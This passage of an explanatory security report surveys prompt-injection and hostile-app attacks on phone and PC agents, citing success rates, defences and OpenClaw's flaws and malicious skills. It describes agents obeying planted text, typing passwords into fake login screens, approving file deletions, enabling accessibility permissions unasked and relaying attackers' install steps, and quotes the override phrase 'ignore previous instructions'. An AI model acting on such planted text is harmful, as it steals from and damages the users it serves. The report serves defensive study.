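| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 106 | 39 | 8 | 44.3% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 89 | 29 | 7 | 40.4% |

Attacks placed in tool responses succeeded least often with every agent. Messages addressed to the user worked well against all four general models, and Gemini 3 Pro was also especially susceptible to web pages and stored records. Attacks aimed at disruption, false content or disclosure of private data often succeeded with most agents, while financial harm was common only with Gemini 3 Pro. Chen and colleagues suggest that disruptive and false-content instructions succeed because they resemble normal work. An agent that manages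 a calendar sometimes has to delete events, so an instruction to delete one doesn't stand out.

Planted text has no effect if the agent's route doesn't pass it. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this happens. When an expert chose a fixed place for the text, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it in 13.3% of tasks and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B in 22.9%. A test that counted these misses as resistance would make the weaker agent look safer. When Jin and colleagues first watched each agent do the task and then placed the text on its usual route, the misses fell to 4.8% and 6.0%.

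The attacks also adapted to the agent. A language model wrote the planted text and revised it based on the agent's responses, for up to 15 attempts per task. Of the 83 attacks, 44 used text that an outsider could publish in an email, message, social post or shop listing. The other 39 used fake dialogs inside a tampered app. The text attacks achieved their full aim in 81.8% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 78.8% against GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, and 78.0% against an agent that paired Gemini with a second model for locating things on the screen.

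These figures are for an attacker with plenty of time and information. A criminal could practice on their own copy of the agent, but would have to guess what the victim will ask for and which screens the agent will visit. When the attacks used ready-made templates instead of adaptive text, the rate was only 10.6% for Gemini but 40.9% for GUI-Owl.

The user may not notice a successful attack. Jin and colleagues studied attacks that stole data or made unauthorised changes, on tasks that the agent could complete when not attacked. Gemini still finished the user's task after 68.1% of the successful attacks, and GUI-Owl after 46.4%. These figures include the fake dialogs. A user who asks for an email summary and gets one has little reason to check whether the agent also forwarded the email to a stranger.

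Agents seem easier to divert when they are already struggling with a task. Jin and colleagues' 83 attacks succeeded against Gemini 85.1% of the time overall, and 90.3% of the time on tasks it failed without an attack. Chen and colleagues similarly report that most of the runs in which an attack diverted Qwen3.5 were on tasks it would have failed anyway. They think a clear instruction gives a confused agent an easy next step. If so, the small models that fit on a phone may be at particular risk, since they fail at many ordinary tasks.

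### Text the user may not see

Agents that read the accessibility tree can receive text that never appears on the screen. In *Not an A11y* (2026), Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues tested this on physical Android phones in August 2026. They used the controlling programs MobileRun and Mobile-Use, each with the open-weight models Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B. In most of their 420 trials, the planted text told the agent to open the phone's settings, find the build number and include it in its answer. The number is harmless, but to find it the agent has to leave the user's task and open another app.

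For the hidden-text test, the researchers built an app that showed ordinary content on the screen and placed the instruction only in the accessibility tree. They also put instructions in a notification, a web page's terms and conditions, a calendar event, a note and a contact. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent disclosed the build number.

| Location of the text | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
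|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an app | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Web page | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Calendar event | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Note | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Contact | 85% | 65% | 60% | 0% |

Each MobileRun figure comes from 20 trials and each Mobile-Use figure from only five, so small differences mean little. Still, the same model gave very different results depending on which program controlled the phone. With a planted note, Qwen disclosed the number in 18 of the 20 MobileRun trials and in none of the five Mobile-Use trials.

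The hidden-text attack requires a stronger attacker than the others. The researchers controlled the app and therefore its accessibility information, whereas someone who writes a review normally controls only the visible words. Hidden text also can't affect an agent that works only from screenshots, such as those Guo and colleagues tested. A stranger can easily send a notification or a calendar invitation, but can less easily edit the user's notes.

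Giving MobileRun screenshots as well as the tree did not reliably protect it. With Gemma, the attack success rate rose from 85% to 90% in the simpler of MobileRun's two modes and fell from 89% to 62% in the mode with a separate planning step. With Qwen, it fell from 55% to 43% in the simpler mode and from 58% to 51% in the planning mode. These averages also include attacks that drew a window over another app and, in the planning mode, attacks that tampered with a guide MobileRun used. The agent still receives the hidden text through the tree and is not required to check that the same words appear in the screenshot. Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that visual input improved agents' performance but made them easier to mislead.

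### Why the rates cannot be ranked

An attack can fail after the agent has read the text, after it has changed its plan or after it has begun to act. Deivasigamani and colleagues recorded these stages separately. Of the five trials with a planted calendar event, Mobile-Use with Qwen changed its plan in three, acted on the new plan in two and disclosed the build number in none. The success rate was 60%, 40% or 0%, depending on which stage counts as success. None of the five studies counts reading or repeating the text as a success, but they differ on which later stages do count.

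| Study | What counts as success | Trials counted | Attacker's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A particular wrong action | Scenarios tested | Simple patterns or expert-written |
| Guo and colleagues | The next action on one screenshot | All altered screenshots | Written for each screenshot |
| Chen and colleagues | Harm completed or partly carried out | Runs that reached the text | Fixed for each task |
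| Jin and colleagues | The attacker's aim fully achieved | All attack tasks | Rewritten, up to 15 attempts |
| Deivasigamani and colleagues | The attacker's aim fully achieved | All trials | Fixed for each location |

The choice of which runs to count can change a result a great deal. In Chen and colleagues' study, MAI-UI-8B's 40.4% is 36 harmful runs out of the 89 that reached the text. Out of all 142 tasks, it would be 25.4%. Leaving out the other runs keeps an agent from looking safe just because it failed to reach the text, but it also means that each agent is scored on a different set of tasks.

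The same attack text can also perform very differently from one study to another. Guo and colleagues tested texts from the *Hijacking JARVIS* collection in three apps, where those texts succeeded more often than the team's own by 5 to 21 percentage points. The templates that worked only 10.6% of the time on Gemini in Jin and colleagues' tests came from the same collection. The ranking of agents by attack success rate can change too. Attacks succeeded less often on GUI-Owl than on Gemini in Chen and colleagues' study but much more often with the templates Jin and colleagues used, although the two teams tested different versions of both models.

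So the gap between about 25% in *MIRAGE* and about 80% in *Mobile Probe* does not show that one group of agents is three times as vulnerable as the other. But in these studies, ordinary-looking text could redirect every model tested under at least some conditions.

None of these rates measures a user's chance of suffering an attack. The researchers put their text where the agent was likely to find it, while a real attacker has to get a review past the shop's moderators and near the top of the page. They also tested models in research software, without the confirmation steps and restrictions of a product such as Gemini's automation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents with mandatory confirmation steps or strict limits on their tools might behave differently.

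### What the tested defences achieved

The easiest defence is to tell the model in its standing instructions not to trust what it reads on the phone. Chen and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. With Qwen3.5, they also tried a three-layer defence that combined a similar instruction, a scanner for planted commands, and a check before each action for unauthorised recipients, risky operations and steps beyond the user's task. The table shows how the 142 runs ended in each case.

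| Model and defence | Harm completed or partly carried out | Attack resisted, user's task completed | Attack resisted, user's task failed | Text not reached | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, none | 64 | 58 | 2 | 18 | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5, safety instruction | 47 | 60 | 20 | 15 | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5, three layers | 45 | 57 | 24 | 16 | 35.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, none | 73 | 48 | 5 | 16 | 57.9% |
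| Gemini 3 Flash, safety instruction | 51 | 53 | 19 | 19 | 41.5% |

The safety instruction prevented a fair number of attacks, but mostly because the agent stopped working. With the instruction, Qwen had 17 fewer harmful runs but completed only two more of the user's tasks. In 18 more runs, it did what neither the attacker nor the user wanted. That is still better than sending a private file to a stranger, but the user has to do the task by hand.

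The three layers added almost no benefit beyond the instruction. They prevented two more harmful runs, but the agent completed three fewer tasks, and with one run per task these differences could be chance. Chen and colleagues found that the scanner caught blatant phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" but missed text that looked like normal app content. An example of such text is the note planted by Deivasigamani and colleagues, a grocery list with the build number as one more item to look up. A provider that adds a filter to its hosted model, as the previous section described, would face the same difficulty.

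Qwen completed 89 of the 142 tasks without planted text and 58 under attack. This drop somewhat overstates the damage, because Chen and colleagues did not count a task as completed if the agent also carried out the attack. They tested the defences only on phones with planted text, so the results do not show how often a defended agent would abandon a harmless task.

To measure false alarms, Guo and colleagues asked a small vision model whether each screenshot looked like an authentic, unmodified app screen. It flagged 58.7% of the altered screenshots but also 36.5% of the clean ones. If the errors were independent, a harmless task with five screens would set off at least one false alarm about 90% of the time. Requiring the model to be more confident before flagging a screenshot barely helped, since it then caught 47.2% of the attacks and still flagged 33.3% of the clean screens. A better detector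 of clumsy editing would not solve the problem either, because Guo and colleagues found no correlation between how realistic an altered screenshot looked and how often it fooled the models.

Liu and colleagues report that basic adversarial training, which means training a model on examples of attacks, did not give effective protection. More deliberation doesn't seem to help either. In Chen and colleagues' tests, attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded more often with its reasoning mode on (57.9%) than off (51.2%), mainly because it partly carried out more attacks instead of giving up. Qwen's rate was similar in a controlling program with planning, memory and error checking (52.3%) and in a simple one (51.6%).

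Deivasigamani and colleagues propose that the controlling program should record where each piece of text came from and check whether each action is necessary for the user's request. If an agent asked to summarise a contact tried to open the phone's settings, the program would block the action or ask the user. They have not tested this across their benchmark. The check could work without recognising malicious wording, but it would have to distinguish an attacker's action from a legitimate one of the same kind, such as an email to a new recipient. Chen and colleagues' third layer already looked for unauthorised recipients and steps outside the task, yet Qwen still carried out at least part of the attack in 45 of the 126 runs that reached the planted text.

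## Attacks by other apps on the same phone

An attacker with an app on the same phone as the agent relies less on luck than one who plants text in a product review and has to hope the agent comes across it. The app may work as an ordinary notes app or game, and Android still keeps it out of other apps' private storage. But it may be able to draw on the screen while the agent is viewing it, alter a screenshot on its way to the model, or read what the agent types.

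In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues published tests of seven such attacks on five open-source agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. In all five, the controlling program runs on a PC and operates the phone through ADB, the debugging tool. The researchers put all seven attacks into one Android app and ran each 20 times per agent, using two phones and a Windows laptop.

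Researchers trace attacks by other apps on the same phone to two weaknesses. A screenshot can contain things that a person looking at the phone can't see. Agents also send text and commands through channels built for debugging or accessibility, some of which other apps can reach.

| Attack | What the malicious app needs | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint text over the screen | Overlay permission | Six models read it in 18 to 20 of 20 trials | Raise the contrast of screenshots (partial) |
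| Text under the rounded corners or camera cutout | Overlay permission | All five agents read it | Mask those areas (a workaround) |
| Fake login screen | Accessibility service | All five agents entered the password in 20 of 20 trials | Check which app is in front before and after each action |
| Altered screenshot | Access to shared storage | Worked in 19 or 20 of 20 trials on four agents; MobA immune | Send the image to the computer without saving it on the phone |
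| Intercepted text entry | No permission | Worked in 20 of 20 trials on Open-AutoGLM, Mobile-Agent-v3 and MobA; the other two immune | Limit which apps can receive the text |
| Typed text read through accessibility | Accessibility service | Worked in 20 of 20 trials on all five agents | None proposed that would stop it |
| Command run on the controlling computer | A way to put text in front of the model, such as an overlay | Worked in 20 of 20 trials on four agents; Open-AutoGLM immune | Keep the model's text separate from the command |

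### Things only the model sees

The faint text is an overlay of almost transparent letters. Zhang and colleagues varied the opacity from 2% to 20% and describe the faintest text as virtually invisible to people. The models read the text about as well at 2% as at 20% because they process the numerical values of the pixels, which differ slightly even where the text is faintest. Raising the screenshot's contrast before the model processes it makes some faint text obvious and washes some out, but it won't catch everything.

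An app can also write text at the edges of the screen that the owner never sees but that appears in every screenshot. This is possible because phones have rounded corners and a cutout for the camera, while the image in memory is a full rectangle. The agent can black out the hidden areas if it knows the shape of the display.

The Hacker News noted in its report on the July paper that an earlier paper, *From Assistants to Adversaries* (2025), had used overlay windows for prompt injection against AppAgent and Mobile-Agent.

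For the fake login screen, the malicious app uses an accessibility service to detect when the messaging app WeChat opens, then covers it with a copy of the WeChat login page within about 50 milliseconds. The agent types in the password that the user included in the request, and the copy disappears to reveal the real app. The Hacker News observes that a person might hesitate at an unexpected password prompt, while the agents never did in 100 trials. But the researchers had told the agents to log in to WeChat, so the prompt wasn't unexpected. The trials show that the agents couldn't tell the copy from the real page, but not whether an agent would give up a password if a login page appeared during an unrelated task.

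The controlling program can catch this trick without analyzing the screen image, by checking whether the app that Android lists as in front is the one the task requires. An overlay is harder to catch this way, because Android still lists the app beneath it as the one in front. Zhang and colleagues say that Android gives third-party agents no trusted mark to distinguish a genuine system dialog from an imitation. They suggest that the platform could add one, for example by cryptographically signing parts of the interface.

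### Channels built for testing

Four of the five agents use ADB to save each screenshot in the phone's shared storage and then copy the file to the computer. The gap between the two steps lasted 50 to 500 milliseconds, which was long enough for the malicious app to change the picture. The phone's display stays the same, so the user sees no sign of the attack. MobA avoids this attack because it sends the image straight to the computer. An agent that has to save a file could take several screenshots in quick succession and check that they match.

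Intercepting text entry is the easiest of the seven attacks. Some agents type by sending a broadcast, a message that Android delivers to every app registered to receive it. The intended receiver is ADB Keyboard, a testing tool that, as documented, accepts text from any sender. Any other app can register for the same broadcast, and Android doesn't ask the user to approve it.

How much leaks depends on the agent. Open-AutoGLM broadcasts everything it types. The Hacker News examined the code of the other two and found that MobA broadcasts the whole text if it contains a single emoji or accented letter, while Mobile-Agent-v3 broadcasts only the unusual characters, so an account number in ordinary digits shouldn't leak from it. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used a calendar entry containing a non-English name, so their result of 20 out of 20 overstates the risk for someone who writes only in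 plain English. Developers can prevent these leaks by addressing the broadcast to one app or by requiring the receiving app to carry the same developer's signature.

An accessibility service can read typed text, including text in password fields, whatever method the agent uses to enter it. This threat predates agents. Deivasigamani and colleagues cite earlier research in which malicious accessibility services exposed private information and operated apps without authority. An attacker with this access needs the fake login page only to make an agent type a password it would otherwise have no reason to enter. The service receives the text as the agent types it and doesn't need to open a file, so the remedy Zhang and colleagues list for this attack, protecting shared files and deleting temporary ones, doesn't address it.

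The most serious attack runs commands on the PC that controls the phone. When the model outputs text to type, the controlling program builds a command to send that text to the phone. Four of the agents paste the text directly into the command. If the text contains certain special characters, the PC treats part of it as a separate command and runs it with the access of whoever started the agent. In the tests, the planted text opened the Windows calculator, but a real attacker could download software or take control of the PC. Android's app isolation doesn't prevent this because the command runs on the PC.

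Zhang and colleagues consider this flaw entirely preventable. The program has to pass the text as a separate item that the computer will never interpret as a command. Open-AutoGLM already does this and also encodes the text first, which removes the special characters.

### Reading an instruction and obeying it

The 18 to 20 successes out of 20 for faint text only measure whether the model could read it. Zhang and colleagues displayed a harmless sentence that stated it was a line of text and gave no instruction. For the corner test they used a short command to open the user's events, but again counted a success when the agent recognised the words. The altered screenshots contained the same harmless sentence or a hidden WeChat icon. These trials establish that an attacker can get words to the model without the user's knowledge. The studies of planted reviews and messages tested whether models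 then follow such words, and found that they did so anywhere from rarely to most of the time.

The trials on the controlling computer come closer to testing whether the model obeys planted text. By the paper's description, the calculator could open only after the model had copied that text into a typing action. This is still a weaker test than whether a model would abandon the user's task to forward a private file. The researchers also ran a combined attack on AppAgent, whose user had asked it to message a contact. A faint notice caused the agent to wait, which gave the malicious app more time to alter the next screenshot. The altered screenshot then led the agent to type a command, which the computer ran. This shows that the steps can work together, but the paper presents it as a case study and gives no success rate.

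The smallest model in the faint-text trials, the nine-billion-parameter AutoGLM-Phone, almost certainly ran on a server or a PC. The Hacker News describes it as running "on the device itself", which would make this a test of a fully local agent, and the paper calls it a compact on-device model, but nothing in the experimental setup puts it on a phone. The controlling program ran on the laptop and fetched the screenshots through ADB. In the setup described in the developer's guide, *AutoGLM-Phone-Multilingual*, users install the program on a computer and connect it to a model hosted online. According to the project's own instructions, *Open AutoGLM*, users can also run the model themselves, locally or on a server, using software that serves it to the controlling program.

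The result still shows that a model of that size can read very faint text. On a real phone, the agent might have to shrink its screenshots to save time, as Dong and Jiang's did. That might make small, faint letters unreadable, but nobody has tested it.

All the measured attacks also require a malicious app on the phone, an agent that is mid-task and, for these five agents, debugging switched on. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people who install apps only from carefully checked stores run less risk. They also describe a variant that needs no malicious app, in which an attacker hides text in the colours of a picture and sends it through a messaging app, where the agent captures it in a screenshot. The models could read text hidden this way, but the researchers didn't measure the attack through a messaging service.

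The study doesn't cover first-party agents or iPhones. According to the paper, an iPhone app can't draw over other apps as an Android app can. Gemini's automation captures a separate virtual display, so an overlay on the phone's main screen might never reach it. The July results therefore can't replace separate tests of first-party agents.

### A tap that lands in the wrong app

Even an agent that reads its screenshot correctly can do harm if the screen changes before it acts. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to write something in a notes app that an attacker controls. The agent takes a screenshot, and its model works out where to tap to create a new note. Meanwhile, the notes app opens a shopping app whose purchase button is in the same place. The agent taps there and buys something.

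Android allows one app to open another, and it delivers a tap to whatever is at that point on the screen. A malicious app can therefore misdirect an agent's tap by opening another app after the agent takes a screenshot but before it acts. The malicious app needs none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous, and it contains no hostile text for a filter to find. Qian and colleagues tested six open-source agents, including AppAgent, Mobile-Agent-v3 and Open-AutoGLM. The average gap between screenshot and action ranged from 4.2 to 15.4 seconds, depending on the agent and task. Misdirecting a single tap worked every time. On a list of 15 aims, such as sending a text message, installing an app or deleting files, the attack achieved at least ten against every agent and all 15 against two of them.

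The researchers made their attacks easier by studying the screen layouts and the agents' timing beforehand. For the attacks with several steps, they also chose target apps that keep their place when the user switches away. A criminal could do the same for popular apps and phones, but would have to repeat the work for different layouts.

Some safety measures made the attack easier. A forced pause for reasoning gives the malicious app more time. When an agent restricted to certain apps found itself in the wrong one, it returned to the attacker's app, where its next tap could be misdirected again. Zhang and colleagues also recommend a list of expected apps, but they want the controlling program to check which app is in front around each action and take a new screenshot if it has changed. Checking immediately before a tap could prevent a misdirected one, whereas an agent that notices the problem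 afterwards can only try to recover. Neither team reports testing this fix.

*Mind the Gap* also makes it less reassuring that some of the July attacks need an accessibility service, which Android users must go through several menus to switch on. Qian and colleagues found that once their app opened the accessibility settings, agents often completed the remaining steps themselves, apparently because they assumed the app needed the service to work. The paper doesn't give a figure for how often this happened. If it is common, agents may be granting a permission that was supposed to be the user's decision.

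App checks may not keep such apps out either. None of the 67 scanners on the malware-checking service VirusTotal flagged Qian and colleagues' app, nor did any of the 48 on a similar service, VirSCAN. These scanners differ from an app store's review, but they look for malicious code, and this app only opened other apps at the wrong moment.

### Who decides when to ask the user

As safeguards, Open-AutoGLM can ask the user to confirm sensitive actions and let the user take over for logins and verification codes, according to its model card, *AutoGLM Phone 9B*. But it asks for confirmation only when the model judges an action to be sensitive, and the model also chooses when to hand over to the user. Open-AutoGLM typed the password in all 20 of the fake login trials.

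Zhang and colleagues argue that a confirmation prompt is unreliable if the deceived model controls when it appears. If a hidden instruction makes a payment look like a routine step in the user's task, the model won't flag it as sensitive and the user won't be asked to confirm it. A prompt also doesn't stop another app from reading what the agent types, because the text leaks even when the agent is doing what the user asked.

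A confirmation dialog offers little more protection if the agent can answer it itself. Qian and colleagues used misdirected taps to bring agents to a dialog for confirming the deletion of selected files. The agents approved the deletion in only one of 60 trials without an earlier message from the malicious app, but in 34 of 60 when the app had first displayed a message that the phone's cache was full and needed clearing. In their introduction, Qian and colleagues describe this as an increase from 0% to 100%, but only Open-AutoGLM approved the deletion all ten times. The other agents approved it between three and eight times out of ten.

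Zhang and colleagues propose that whether an action needs confirmation should depend on what it does, regardless of what the model believes is on the screen. The controlling program would recognise that the agent was about to send money or delete a file and ask the user through a separate channel that the agent couldn't operate. The user could then refuse even if the model had misread the screen.

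A tap is only a point on the screen, so a safety check can't tell from the tap alone what it will do. In two examples from the same kind of task in *MobileGrail*, tapping "Delete link" only opens another dialog, while tapping "Share" after choosing a recipient shares the item at once. A program that waits for a final confirmation screen would miss the second case. *MobileGrail* therefore doesn't count it as an error when its safety model objects early to designated actions of this kind, but the model must still block the final step. The safety model also has to interpret what is happening, and if it works from the same altered screenshot as the agent, an attacker may be able to deceive both.

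*Coati* (2026) moves part of this job out of the model. It notes that many designs for checking agents ask a model to judge its own progress. In its design, the controlling program tracks pending irreversible steps and uses this record to decide when the agent can act quickly and when it needs more thought. *Coati* aims at speed and reliability, so it isn't evidence of protection against a hostile app. Still, a confirmation rule could use the program's record of pending steps. The rule would be simpler to write for apps that offer named actions, because the program can learn much more from "send payment" than from a tap.

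### The maintainers' response

Zhang told The Hacker News in July that his team had emailed the maintainers of the affected projects before publishing but received no reply. The team had first approached the technology companies Tencent and Alibaba, but the projects didn't fall clearly within the companies' usual programmes for security reports. None of the five projects had published a security policy or a dedicated address for reports.

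When The Hacker News checked the code on 17 July, the saved screenshots, unsafe commands and broadcasts were all still there. AppAgent's code removed a few special characters from the text before using it, but left others that the computer can treat as the start of a new command. It is unclear whether any maintainer has replied or repaired the flaws since then. Zhang said his team had no evidence that anyone had used the attacks outside a controlled setting.

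The missing repairs don't need new research. MobA already handles screenshots safely and Open-AutoGLM already handles commands safely, so each project could copy the other's method. Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents, had a similar flaw that could let text from a model reach the computer's command line. Microsoft disclosed the flaw in May, with two entries in the public register of vulnerabilities and a repaired version for developers to install.

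## Attacks on agents running on personal computers

The most serious attack that Zhang and colleagues tested began on a phone and did its damage on the PC that controlled the phone. A program on a PC can usually open the user's documents, run commands, and read passwords and keys that other programs have saved in the user's folders. An agent has the same access as soon as the user starts it, even before it is connected to any online accounts.

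On a computer, an attacker may be able to get a password just by having the agent open a file, whereas on a phone the attacker has to catch it on the screen or as the agent types it. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tried 205 attacks on QClaw, a variant of OpenClaw, and 113 of them (55.1%) worked. The success rate was 85.7% for attacks on stored credentials, such as password files and the keys developers use to log in to servers, and 80% for attempts to send data off the machine.

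This access also makes such an agent useful. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) quotes the AI strategist Nate Jones, who argues that an agent has to read files and use credentials, so its users have to open boundaries that security teams spent 20 years building.

### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw probably has the best-documented security record of any agent for personal computers. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. After Anthropic objected to the name, the agent became Moltbot in late January 2026 and OpenClaw within days. By May it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) treats OpenClaw as representative because commercial agents often borrow the design or code of projects like it.

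Owners give OpenClaw tasks through an ordinary chat app. In an example from Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026), OpenClaw watches a mailbox for security notices and sends a Telegram message when a notice mentions a product the owner uses.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes how OpenClaw handles a request sent through a chat app. An adapter for the app receives the owner's message, checks the sender against a list of permitted people, and passes the message to the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's machine and connects the other parts. OpenClaw then combines the message with the earlier conversation, its standing instructions and the text of any add-on skills, and sends the result to the model. If the model replies with a command, the gateway passes it to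 another process, which runs it either directly on the computer or inside a container, a closed-off environment with its own files.

The owner of an OpenClaw agent chooses its model. In OpenClaw 2.0, released on 31 August, new OpenAI setups start with GPT-5.6 models and new local setups start with the open-weight Gemma 4, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenClaw 2.0 Released As The Open-Source AI Assistant's Biggest Update Yet* (2026).

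A skill is a folder of plain-language instructions, often with a script for the agent to run. Anyone with a GitHub account can publish one on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. *VeriGrey* (2026) notes that the second most downloaded skill lets an agent find and add other skills by itself.

By default, OpenClaw runs commands without asking the owner for approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes this as a deliberate choice for a machine with one trusted owner. It also means that anyone who can message the agent can use its tools. OpenClaw's developers attribute most failures to the agent doing what someone asked in a message.

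### Flaws in the program

Between 31 January and 15 April 2026, researchers filed 470 security advisories, or reports of flaws, against OpenClaw. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted them by the part of the program at fault. The gateway's connections accounted for 121, including seven critical flaws, and the chat adapters for 119. Another 77 concerned the rules that decide which commands the agent may run.

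Many adapters identified users by names that someone else could take. If an owner allowed only "alice" to give orders through the chat service Nextcloud Talk, any other user could change their display name to "alice" and take control of the agent. The Telegram adapter had a similar flaw because it accepted usernames, which one person can give up and another can claim. OpenClaw's own tests had treated matching by username as correct behavior. The developers fixed both adapters by accepting only the permanent identifier that each service assigns to an account. Thirteen advisories describe versions of this mistake. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the repetition to the lack of shared code for checking identity.

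The command rules were harder to get right. An owner can restrict the agent to a list of permitted commands, but OpenClaw identified each command from its text. The same command can be written in many ways, and researchers kept finding versions that bypassed the list.

The best-known flaw, CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker take over after a single click. According to the security company Adversa AI, OpenClaw's control page trusted a gateway address supplied from outside, which let an attacker obtain the owner's token, the secret that authorises control of the agent. According to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), an attacker with the token can control the agent completely and run code on the owner's computer. Tenable credits a researcher at the company depthfirst with finding the flaw. The developers fixed it in version 2026.1.29 at the end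 of January, but Techzine reports that most of the installations then visible on the internet ran older versions.

The total of 470 advisories doesn't measure successful attacks, and it partly reflects how many researchers were looking for flaws. It also leaves out much of the danger from prompt injection, because OpenClaw's developers close a report of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a rule, a login or a sandbox. The low number of advisories about the text that reaches the model, 11, is therefore not evidence that planted text rarely works.

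### Installations open to the internet

On a normal installation, OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only from the same computer. OpenClaw's *Security* lists container images as an exception because they accept outside connections by default. This may be why Techzine says that OpenClaw generally accepts outside connections by default.

Many owners open the gateway to outside connections themselves. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, describes people who rent a cheap server so they can reach their agent from anywhere, then get an error message when they set the gateway to accept outside connections. Some turn off the check that causes the error. Others put a forwarding program in front of the gateway, which makes every visitor look like a local user and can leave the agent with no login. The first version named OpenClaw required a password or token, but it accepted the single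 letter "a".

Security companies counted these open installations in several ways. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for the title of the control page. Cruz's company, Bitsight, scanned OpenClaw's usual port every day and added up the distinct installations. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports a scan that matched the control page's browser-tab icon, according to ClawDocs' *Security Overview*. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) looked for installations with the one-click flaw. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) used a Censys search that recognises the software from its responses. According to Claw Times, the highest figure comes from Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks, who ran a live Censys search during an interview.

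| Count | Date in 2026 | Open installations | What it indicates about a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Most still required a token |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Newer versions required a login, however weak |
| SecurityScorecard | Early February | Over 40,000 | The company flagged 35.4% as vulnerable |
| *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | 3 February | Over 17,500 | All reported as having the one-click flaw |
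| Maor, in Claw Times | March | Almost 500,000 | Nothing beyond being reachable |
| CyberDesserts | 31 March | 63,070 | Nothing beyond being reachable |

A "vulnerable" label usually means that an installation appears to run a version with a known flaw, not that anyone has broken in. The reported share of vulnerable installations also varies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives 63% for SecurityScorecard's scan, while the company itself gives 35.4%. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 installations to earlier breaches, but this doesn't show that the attackers got in through OpenClaw. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) reports stronger evidence from scans in January, which found more than 900 gateways that had no login and were leaking keys and conversations.

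Maor's figure is nearly eight times the CyberDesserts one, although both came from Censys searches in the same month. The lower figure is more trustworthy because CyberDesserts published its query, which counted only servers that Censys had identified as OpenClaw and scanned within the previous day or so. *ASTELD* (2026) nevertheless repeats Maor's figure of half a million, and adds that attackers could directly exploit more than 15,000 of the installations. CyberDesserts reports that exposure fell by 53% from a February peak of 135,000, but the peak figure came from SecurityScorecard, so a difference in method may explain some of the drop.

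These figures are weaker evidence about home computers than they seem. About half of the 63,070 installations were on the servers of three Chinese cloud companies, even though China had told state enterprises and agencies on 11 March not to install OpenClaw on office devices. An agent on a rented server can't read files on its owner's laptop, but an attacker who takes it over still gets access to the email and other accounts the owner has connected.

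Attackers look for open gateways. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on OpenClaw's default port and received the first probes within minutes. The more skilled attackers ignored the model and tried to send commands straight to the gateway. Help Net Security reports that the version 2.0 installer blocks network setups that would leave the agent without a login, which removes one cause of exposure. Installations that aren't updated don't get this protection.

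### Malicious skills

Suwansathit and colleagues examined a ClawHub skill called "yahoofinance" that offered stock market data. Its instructions listed an extra program as a requirement and included steps for installing it. The agent relayed these instructions to the user as its own advice. A user who trusted the agent would then run the attacker's program, which had nothing to do with finance.

OpenClaw's rules on commands couldn't stop this attack, because the user, not the agent, ran the program. A scanner that checked the skill would have found no harmful code, since the skill only pointed to downloads elsewhere. OpenClaw is vulnerable because it gives the text of a skill the same authority as the owner's instructions. It also installed skills without checking a digital signature, which would have shown who published them and whether anyone had changed them.

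Between 27 January and 1 February, researchers found more than 230 malicious skills on ClawHub and GitHub. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that they were disguised as tools for cryptocurrency trading and managing social media. Koi Security then checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341, or 12%, were malicious, according to ClawDocs' *Known Vulnerabilities*. longform.social reports a later count of 1,184 malicious skills, as the marketplace grew past 13,700 skills.

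The company Snyk reports that 36% of skills contain security flaws, and this figure is also widely cited. A flawed skill isn't necessarily malicious, so the figure can't be added to the others.

By July, ClawHub hosted more than 56,000 skills, according to *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026). When OpenClaw isn't sure which skill a request refers to, it searches ClawHub and takes the top result. An attacker whose skill ranks first may therefore not need to persuade a person to choose it.

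*Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported new malicious skills in June, including two that stole data from Macs. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described a method that defeats checks made when a skill is published. The company Zenity Labs found that attackers had copied existing skills and only later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though some of those may predate the harmful code.

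### Poisoned packages, open servers and altered models

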